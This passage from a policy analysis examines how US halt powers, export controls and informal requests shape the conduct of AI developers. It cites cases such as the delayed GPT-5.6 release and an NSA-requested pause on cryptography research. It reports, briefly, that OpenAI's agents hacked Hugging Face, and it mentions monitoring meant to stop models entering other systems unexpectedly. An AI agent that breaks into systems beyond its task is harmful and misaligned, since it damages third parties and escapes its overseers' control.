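The 25% chip charge rests on a different law, which does mention duties. A court may never rule on the charge. The Congressional Research Service observes that Nvidia has little reason to challenge it, because the government could refuse the licences if the company won. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants somebody to sue, argues that others could, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American customers facing longer waits. In March, the Service mentioned only one lawsuit, in which two Nvidia shareholders sought access to company records but didn't ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

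A company under a halt order could easily end up in Nvidia's position. If the government offers to lift the order in return for staff, computing power or early access to models, the company may accept rather than spend a year in court. Anthropic's settlement after the June order included promises of all three.

### Whether readiness caused the bargaining

US officials bargained over controls they already had, but this doesn't show that having the controls ready made them bargain. Earlier American governments also had broad export powers, and they generally kept security controls out of trade negotiations. Padilla said that China had been trying to make security controls negotiable for more than 40 years. The main change in 2025 was that US officials were willing to bargain over them, although the US also had more to offer after restricting chips that China badly wanted.

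IEEPA never mentions tariffs, and for half a century no president had read it to allow them, but an administration that wanted leverage used it to impose them anyway. As with Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, officials acted without clear authority until the courts stepped in.

Readiness probably affected how quickly the controls changed. The Commerce Department imposed the H20 requirement by notifying the companies, and its H200 rule took effect on the day it was published, both without prior public comment. If each change had required months of consultation, officials would have struggled to impose a control in April and offer to remove it by July. Because they could act without this delay, they could more easily restrict the chips and trade the restriction away.

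Some members of Congress want to slow the loosening of chip export controls. A bill from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would generally prohibit licences for certain chips to China unless Congress passed a law approving them. It would also require the government to notify Congress of such sales (Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). A law on AI halts could similarly require officials to publish any payment or promise they received for lifting an order. This would make halts less useful for bargaining without delaying urgent ones.

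### Whether leading AI companies gain from restrictions

The usual argument that large companies benefit from regulation is that its fixed costs take a smaller share of their revenue. If testing and legal work cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. The larger company may welcome the rule because it loses little and some of its competitors give up.

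Critics have made this accusation against AI companies for years. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulator.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among its most important customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, California's vetoed 2024 bill and Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law also have thresholds that exempt smaller developers. These exemptions largely answer the worry about startups, but they do less for a company that has just outgrown them. A company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million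 would face the whole $20 million, about 4% of its revenue, while competing with companies twenty times its size.

Lobbying over the 2024 bill is better evidence than general statements, because the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, owner of the AI developer xAI, supported it. If shutdown rules plainly favoured the leading developers, more of them would probably have supported the bill.

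OpenAI's position also shows that a company's general support for regulation is a poor guide to whether it will support a particular bill. In May 2023 its chief executive, Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and that the rules should spare smaller companies. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Its objection to a patchwork of state laws may have been sincere, but the bill was also the one most likely to bind the company soon.

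Chip controls divide American companies more predictably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with the Chinese developers who want Nvidia's chips, as Dong points out. They also need scarce chips themselves, so keeping chips out of China could weaken their rivals and shorten their own wait. Nvidia loses sales under the controls and lobbied hard to be allowed to make them. Each side has a financial reason to believe its own security arguments, though those arguments may be right.

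Whether a halt helps the leading company depends on how it is designed. Suppose three companies' best models score 100, 90 and 80 on a test of general ability. A halt on training anything above 100 stops only the leader for now, and lets the other two catch up. A halt on all new releases keeps the leader ahead for as long as it lasts, because customers have no better model to switch to. An order against the leader's model alone sends its customers to its rivals. A company's support for "a halt" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind, and support is most persuasive when it comes from those who would lose under the version they propose.

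Large companies can also gain influence through technical standards, such as the scale for rating safeguard bypasses that Anthropic and others began drafting after the June order. A regulator without enough expert staff might adopt the scale unchanged. The scale could be good, since the companies know such bypasses better than almost anyone, but they would be helping to decide which flaws justify taking a competitor's model offline.

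## How developers comply with powers that are never used

A government's power to stop AI can change what a company does even if no official gives an order. The company only has to think that an order is possible and would hurt it more than voluntarily doing what officials want. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, every other American developer had a reason to make that comparison.

### Why a company complies early

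A company that receives a request from officials will comply if

x < (r − s)F + g

Here x is what complying costs the company and F is what a formal order would cost it. The chance of an order is r if the company refuses and s if it complies. The variable g is any other gain from complying, such as customers' approval or avoiding an accident the company would want to prevent anyway.

Suppose officials ask 100 companies to delay a release by two weeks. The delay would cost each company 20, an order would cost it 300, and complying brings no other gain.

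| | Chance of an order after refusing | Chance of an order after complying | Expected saving from complying | Companies' choice | Orders issued | Companies held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready power | 4% | 1% | 9 | Refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Ready power | 15% | 1% | 42 | Comply | 1 | 100 |

When the government prepares the power, it issues one order instead of four, but the number of companies held back rises from four to 100. Someone who counted only orders would wrongly conclude that preparation had made the government more restrained.

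Complying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of an order. If officials would punish a company they disliked however careful it was, the chance of an order after complying (s) would be almost as high as the chance without complying (r). With r at 15% and s at 13%, complying saves the company only 6, so it would refuse the delay. Arbitrary use of a power therefore gives companies less reason to be safe, though it may give them a strong reason to flatter officials.

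A request is also easy for the official to make, because it needs no statute and provokes less backlash than a halt. Suppose a two-week delay does 5 units of harm to society, takes 1 unit of effort to arrange and would avert 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. An honest official would request the delay once the chance of danger passed 6%, even if they needed a 15% chance to order a halt. Some restrictions requested at that lower threshold will be sensible because they are mild, but there will be more restrictions overall.

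### Studies of pollution and sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions, the best-known theory of penalties held in reserve. A regulator starts with persuasion at the bottom and moves up through warnings, fines and prosecution only if a company keeps refusing to cooperate. At the top, the company loses its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom because companies know that harsher penalties are available.

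Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that a regulator whose only penalty was drastic would be weak, because companies would know that officials could rarely justify using it. American officials dealing with AI have few established options between making a request and taking a model off the market. The June order made removal a believable threat, which probably made later requests more persuasive.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that cut pollution to forestall a law. People harmed by pollution have to spend time and money organising before they can lobby effectively. Companies can therefore clean up just enough that organising no longer seems worthwhile. They do less than the law would have required, and both sides avoid the expense of a political fight.

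To test this, they studied releases of toxic chemicals in American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher, as the model predicts. But conservationists also organise boycotts, talk to newspapers and sue, so the result can't separate fear of a new law from other public pressure.

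Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Inspections may therefore do more than threats to make voluntary commitments work, although the threatened plants may also have been worse run to begin with.

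Research on economic sanctions between countries explains why successful threats are easy to miss. Daniel Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that a government that expects to give in to sanctions should do so before they start, to avoid the harm they would cause. He found that many attempts at coercion did end at the threat stage, and that these won larger concessions than sanctions that took effect.

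A country might threaten 100 others with sanctions. Sixty give way, and it imposes sanctions on the other 40, ten of which then give way too. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 25%, but the policy worked 70 times out of 100. Lists of threats are also incomplete, because a government that threatens another privately and then backs down has no reason to announce it.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

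On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them.

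The request followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. CAISI, the government's testing body, then examined the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the company set the public launch for 9 July.

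A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when to release their models. That is legally correct, since the president's June executive order declined to authorise mandatory approval. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026.

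OpenAI had its own reasons to wait. It justified a phased release partly by saying that tests couldn't capture every way people might use Sol or combine it with other tools. Human testers also had two more weeks of attacks on the safeguards to run before launch, and the public waited only 13 days. The request may therefore have added little delay.

OpenAI had found that Sol fell short of the company's own threshold for critical cyber danger. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company said openly that it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default. Altman reportedly told staff that the request would delay the full release.

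Public pressure explains the least, because officials made their request before the public had seen the models. OpenAI's own caution could explain a short preview, but a power held in reserve is a much better explanation for why the government had a say in who took part. OpenAI called the arrangement the "strongest path to broader availability", which is close to the reasoning in the formula. OpenAI accepted a small delay when a rival's best public model had already been offline for two weeks.

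OpenAI's restriction of a later model, Astra, looks more like its own choice. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI prepared to release Astra broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Astra had reached the critical threshold that Sol had not, and the restriction followed from a rule OpenAI had set for itself. But by then OpenAI knew how officials had reacted to weaker models in June.

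### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

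The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the White House said that by 31 December the companies would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they planned to monitor their models, including to stop them getting into other computer systems unexpectedly. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By then they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

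Any legal threat behind the Accord was weak. The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. A company that refused to sign would have had little reason to expect a new law soon. It might have had more reason to fear an improvised order like the one in June, or the president's anger.

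Public pressure was much stronger. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and a class action over the breach was under way. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months earlier. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies in that position benefit if they can show that somebody is checking their work.

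Some signatories had already agreed to more than the Accord asked for. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities grew. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators, as Perez recounts. After signing the Accord, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

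Public pressure and the companies' own judgment therefore explain the Accord better than any unused power does. The companies may also have hoped to forestall stricter rules, as polluters do in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety, a useful argument against bills such as the SAFE AI Act.

The December deadlines will be easy to check but don't reveal much about safety, because a company can hire an auditor in a week and then give it little access. Short and Toffel's results suggest watching whether anybody inspects the companies closely, since the Accord has no penalties and Congress hasn't given a regulator the job. Companies that start missing deadlines once the news moves on were probably responding mostly to public pressure, while those that keep meeting them probably wanted the controls anyway.

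### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects the government's own, made a much less public request in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked the companies to pause this work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption.

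VandeHei was unsure whether every company had paused. The next day, a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

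Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI mentioned neither a request nor a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and would not publish their methods. They described searching for weaknesses as good practice because it gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

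The statement and the reports can both be true. A company may stop looking for new weaknesses, keep quiet about it and still think stopping is a bad policy in the long run. The NSA's proposed rules gave the companies a reason to express that view indirectly. The agency was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users could do, and giving itself the first look at any important finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

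Public pressure can't explain a pause that the public didn't know about. The companies' own judgment explains why they restricted access to the findings, since publishing a method for breaking widely used encryption would be reckless. It explains less well why they stopped the research, at least at Anthropic, which endorsed the case against slowing it. Altman, by contrast, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to make such decisions. He may well have believed this, but a chief executive whose company depends on the government's goodwill would probably say it even if he didn't.

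A power held in reserve most likely explains Anthropic's full pause. The company had already faced an export order and a supply chain label that year, and the government had restricted encryption exports in the 1990s, so Anthropic had good reason to set r high. However, there is no evidence of an actual threat, and a company that discovers a danger to the world's banks and hospitals might listen to the NSA without being threatened.

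One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on the same problems, the pause could have used up about two-thirds of that lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

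### Restrictions that nobody has to defend

The public knew about the June order within hours, so Anthropic, its customers and journalists could challenge it. When a company "voluntarily" agrees to a request instead, it has no order to appeal.

Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thinks the government has repurposed old powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who was working at OpenAI by late July, complained about an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Critics warn that officials who publish no criteria can decide which companies reach the market and leave the others with no legal remedy.

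The pressure may go well beyond the cases that became public. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei approves, and describes the NSA's work on encryption as smart and proactive. If the report is right, companies have been asking for permission that the White House says they don't need.

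An unused power can restrict developers more than a used one. The June order lasted 19 days, while the cryptography pause at Anthropic had lasted about two months by early December and had no announced end. The pause covered only one area of research, however, and the company's products stayed on sale. Limits on formal powers can encourage officials to use informal requests instead. An official who can't require approval before a release can still ask for a delay without making findings, reporting to Congress or keeping the response proportionate.

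Informal pressure also has advantages. OpenAI's preview kept Sol available to trusted partners, whereas the June order took Fable 5 away from everyone. Officials and engineers can adjust a request within a day, and a company can suggest a better one. There was also a good reason for secrecy in the cryptography case, because announcing a pause would have alerted every hostile government that there was something to find. That reason weakened after the NSA's public warning on 2 December.

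### What the courts allow

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which officials restricted speech by pressuring a private company. A Rhode Island commission had sent a book wholesaler lists of titles it considered unsuitable for people under 18. The commission thanked the wholesaler for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer visited to ask what the wholesaler had done about them. The wholesaler stopped selling the books to adults as well as children and returned the unsold copies.

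The commission had no power to punish anyone, and the wholesaler could in theory ignore it. The Court still ruled eight to one that the scheme was unconstitutional, reasoning that people don't lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from public officers. The commission had in effect banned books that no court had found obscene, without giving publishers a hearing or asking a judge.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more power, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers and banks in New York. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she urged them to consider the reputational risks of dealing with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she had also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

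The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten punishment to suppress its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. But in July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018.

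These cases would help most if officials used AI powers to punish a company for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. They would help less against a request to delay a model over its hacking abilities, because officials would be trying to prevent harm and the courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects access to an AI model. Research papers on cryptography are more clearly speech, but the government would argue that publishing a particular attack endangers national security.

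Someone also has to sue, and in both cases it was the publishers or the NRA, while the company under pressure complied. Customers or researchers could try the same against an informal AI restriction, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would make it difficult. In that case, users and two states said federal officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts. The Court dismissed the claim 6–3, largely because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before the officials contacted them. A customer who sued over the GPT-5.6 delay would face the same problem, since OpenAI had its own reasons for a phased release.

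### A record with no orders in it

Suppose Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act and officials issue no orders under it for five years. The reason could be that no dangerous incident occurred, that companies became more careful to avoid an order, that officials were too timid to act when they should have, or that they got what they wanted by phoning companies instead. The lack of orders alone would not show whether the power was harmless, as supporters might say, or useless, as opponents might.

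To help tell these apart, researchers could also compare the safeguards of companies just above and just below the bill's $500 million revenue line. If those above it became more careful when the law took effect and the others didn't, the law probably had an effect without being enforced. If companies above the line also began giving up lawful products that officials disliked, the unused power was doing harm. The comparison would be rough, though, because so few companies are that size.

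Dates would also help show whether a company was using its own judgment or responding to officials. It was probably using its own judgment if it drafted the restriction before officials contacted it, and probably responding to them if it lifted the restriction as soon as they were satisfied. OpenAI's preview partly fits both descriptions. It would be easier to interpret if officials had to log every request to delay or withdraw a model, with their reasons and the company's answer, and send the log to Congress. Congress could let officials delay publication where secrecy protects the public, as it may have with the cryptography findings, but still require them to publish eventually.

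## How developers race, relocate or design around expected restrictions

Officials hope that a company will comply voluntarily if it thinks they might stop its model. But that expectation can also lead the company to act before it can be stopped, build something the rule doesn't cover, or keep quiet about what its model can do. There is little direct evidence from AI, and the best studies of these responses are about forests and oil.

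### Hurrying before the rule applies

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the American South. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner with woodpeckers may not damage their habitat. An owner whose pines are suitable but empty may cut them, and cutting them early ensures no woodpecker moves in.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 plots of private pine forest in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Protecting one woodpecker colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. For a plot with 50-year-old trees, the chance that the owner cut them during those six years was about 44% with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and 51% with many colonies. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years earlier than owners near few. Lueck and Michael think that most owners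 changed nothing and a few changed a lot, since the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

Early cutting removed an estimated 5,000 to 15,000 acres of woodpecker habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies. But the law also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and nobody could measure how much habitat that saved. The study therefore shows that the law had a perverse effect, but not that the woodpeckers would have been better off without it.

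Announcing a restriction can prompt people to act before it takes effect. When federal officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat, owners cut down mature pines before the maps were finished, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that the prospect of habitat protection brought land development forward by about a year.

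Landowners may rush less when the rule burdens them less. In a 2004 draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting in the mid-1990s. By then officials had roughly halved the acreage that an owner had to protect. They had also begun to promise owners who looked after their existing birds no further restrictions if more arrived. The change in policy may not explain the whole difference, because the later sample covered 530 smaller landowners and included less information about their timber.

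The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a similar argument about fossil fuels, which he called the green paradox. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $60 today and its owner expects $63 next year. At 5% interest, the owner does equally well selling now or waiting. If owners expect a climate law to push next year's price down to $55, they sell now. A law meant to reduce oil use then increases it until the law takes effect.

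In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) tested this on a US climate bill that failed in 2010. They tracked the bill's chances each day using a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would pass. When the chances rose, oil futures prices fell, especially for oil with the latest delivery dates. Large changes in the odds mostly followed committee meetings scheduled well in advance, so oil prices are unlikely to have caused them. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2% in the short run.

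Other tests found smaller effects. Lemoine (2017) estimates in *Green expectations* that the debate over the same climate effort may have added 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of annual US emissions. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied a US acid rain programme announced years before it took effect. Coal prices fell, as Sinn's argument predicts, but power plants didn't switch to dirtier coal, seemingly because market conditions and other regulations prevented it.

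Publishing a model's weights is AI's closest parallel to cutting timber. A developer who expects a ban on open-weight releases in March can publish in February, and no later order will get the weights back. Unless the law exempts existing models, a developer gains much less by rushing to release a model that runs on its own servers, because the model can still be halted after release.

Competition also limits how much faster developers can go. A company racing its rivals already trains as quickly as its chips and electricity allow, just as the power plants were already constrained by other rules. It can still shorten testing. If it cut a month of safety tests to a week for fear of restrictions, it would release the model only slightly sooner, and the model would be more likely to have a flaw that justified a halt.

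### Staying just below a limit

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits, one for processing power and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 chip reached the second limit, which was 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was nearly the same chip with its connection slowed to 400. In 2023 it did the same to its newer H100, whose connection ran at 900, and called the result the H800.

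Nvidia did this legally and openly. Slower connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, so the limit had some effect. But each chip kept nearly all its processing power, and Chinese engineers found ways to work around the slower connections. DeepSeek trained the base model for its reasoning model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the US government dropped its limit on connection speed between chips and measured processing power in a way that covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but plenty of fast memory, making it better suited to running models than training them. Officials restricted the H20 in April 2025 and later bargained over it. Each round of redesign and restriction can take a long time. The A800 was on sale for about a year before the new rule covered it.

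In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a suspicious reader might conclude that Anthropic was staying below that threshold to avoid the law.

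Better algorithms are a more likely explanation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits them with a large part of the recent growth in what AI can do, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in an estimate Carlsmith cites, a model that once took 4 × 10^26 operations takes 10^26 sixteen months later. Even a developer who had never heard of the law would end up below its limit, because using less computation for training leaves more chips for research and customers.

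Anthropic's reported use of computation also doesn't look like an attempt to avoid the law. A company trying to do that would give up as little computation as possible, so it would train its models just under the 10^26 threshold. In many cases Anthropic used "considerably less" than that, according to a passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply pointed out that the passage's word "most" means the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, could have exceeded the threshold. If even one did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California's law, and keeping its other models small would gain it little.

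OpenAI also shows signs of rapid progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The faster fall could come from better methods or more computation, so it only weakly supports the explanation.

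The evidence of avoidance would be stronger if models had clustered just under the limit after legislators chose it, or if engineers had stopped training runs early for no technical reason. Without such evidence, Kaplan's figures mostly show that a fixed limit on computation stops covering dangerous models even if nobody tries to evade it, so the expert panel in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan is very important.

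Replacing computation with another measure would give developers new ways to avoid restrictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. But as Kaplan points out, loss measures only the first stage of training. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and put its effort into the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

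Developers have a simpler way to avoid the AI Kill Switch Act, since it seems to cover only models that a company offers to others. A developer could keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one. Few companies would do this for long just to avoid the law, because they would lose revenue. But people who fear losing control of AI worry most about this kind of private use.

### Moving work abroad

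When a country restricts what happens inside its borders, companies can do the work elsewhere. Chinese developers did this by renting American chips in foreign data centres, which is why the US tightened its export rules in November 2026.

American developers would find it hard to relocate. A frontier data centre takes years to build and needs enormous amounts of electricity, and US export law still applies to American chips in other countries. An order addressed to the company would also apply wherever its servers were. A halt in one country is therefore more likely to affect where companies build their next data centres than to make them move existing ones.

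Threats to leave are poor evidence that a company will relocate. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law then under discussion. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Companies will make such threats more often than they mean them, because a threat is easy to make and may soften the rule.

### Losing foreign customers

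CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* questions whether any foreign government would want American AI agents that someone in America can switch off remotely. The June order against Anthropic is a rough test of this, because foreign customers lost two frontier models overnight. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) says they had little warning.

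Governments were alarmed. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for more technological independence (The Decoder). Some European experts wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy.

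Companies were less keen to leave American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses that opposed pressure to buy European and thought the priority should be adopting AI as fast as they realistically could. Many preferred to mix American and local suppliers. They also had few good alternatives, because the models from Europe's best-known developer, France's Mistral, lag behind the American ones, and the continent is short of large data centres and cheap power.

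The evidence since June supports a weaker claim than CyberScoop's. Foreign buyers dislike the risk and some will keep a backup, but this comes from reports of what people said in the weeks after a shock. Cancelled contracts would be much better evidence. Some of the movement also began before June, since the European Parliament had by then replaced Google with a French search engine and several governments had moved public systems off Microsoft. The danger to American companies will grow if foreign or open-weight models become good enough to replace theirs.

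It also isn't clear that a kill switch law would add much to the risk. Developers can already cut off any model that runs on their servers, and the US government showed in June that it could make them do so without a new law. Foreign customers had the most to fear from an order based on nationality. A statute that required evidence of danger and treated all users alike might reassure them, if it also stopped officials from using export law as they have before.

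CyberScoop's better argument is that attackers could target a shutdown mechanism to disable a bank or a power grid that relies on AI agents. In 1993 the National Security Agency designed the Clipper Chip, which encrypted calls but gave the government a way in, and a researcher found a serious flaw in it a year later. Developers can already shut down their models, so the extra danger depends on who else gets that ability. Chips that stop when an official withholds a signature would be more exposed to attack than a rule requiring a company to obey shutdown orders.

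### Investing less

In a 1995 article, *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, the political scientist Barry Weingast wrote that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also "strong enough to confiscate the wealth of its citizens". People build less when they expect to lose what they build, so neither weakening the state nor simply strengthening it solves the problem. He proposed political institutions that leave rulers worse off if they break their own limits.

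Frontier AI fits the dilemma well. Developers want the government to protect their weights from foreign spies, but the officials who could do this would know where the models run and how to reach them. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on a data centre that should bring in $13 billion, or $3 billion if the government arbitrarily halts it or a rival steals the model and undercuts the company. With a 20% chance of a halt and no risk of theft, the expected return is $11 billion and the company builds. With a 40% chance, the return is $9 billion and it doesn't. A 40% chance of theft alone would also deter the company, and a government too weak to halt the data centre may also be too weak to prevent the theft.

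The oil industry offers some evidence about how companies invest when they expect restrictions. In *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) used transcripts of investor calls to measure how exposed 117 oil and gas companies were to climate policy. They estimate that climate policy reduced the industry's investment in finding and producing oil and gas by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. A typical increase in a company's exposure was associated with about 3% less investment, and a typical increase in uncertainty about policy with about 4% less.

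This can be true alongside the green paradox, although Bogmans and colleagues present the two as contradictory. An oil owner can pump existing wells faster while drilling fewer new ones. An AI developer might similarly rush out a nearly finished model and cancel the data centre for its successor. Data centres, like oil platforms, take years to pay for themselves, so expected restrictions should affect them more than they affect next month's release.

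Whether lower investment is harmful depends on what the company cuts. Barnett and Scher would welcome fewer data centres for frontier training, but hardly anyone wants less spending on safety research, which companies fund from the same revenue. There is no sign so far that companies in general are investing less. Even Anthropic, after an export order and a supply chain label in one year, was preparing to sell shares to the public in September.

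### Disclosing less

Some American landowners go further than cutting trees early. They kill the protected animal, bury it and tell nobody, a practice known as "shoot, shovel, and shut up". In 1987 a Florida development company was found guilty of killing two woodpeckers and destroying about 200 of their nesting trees. Two of its top officials paid a total of $400,000 in fines. Nobody knows how many landowners have done this without being caught.

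AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, and several proposals would let officials use that knowledge as grounds for restricting them. Under one of the protections in Anthropic's plan for a federal law, the agency could act if the developer itself found a significant risk of catastrophe. That gives the developer a reason to search less thoroughly for such risks or to describe its findings in milder terms.

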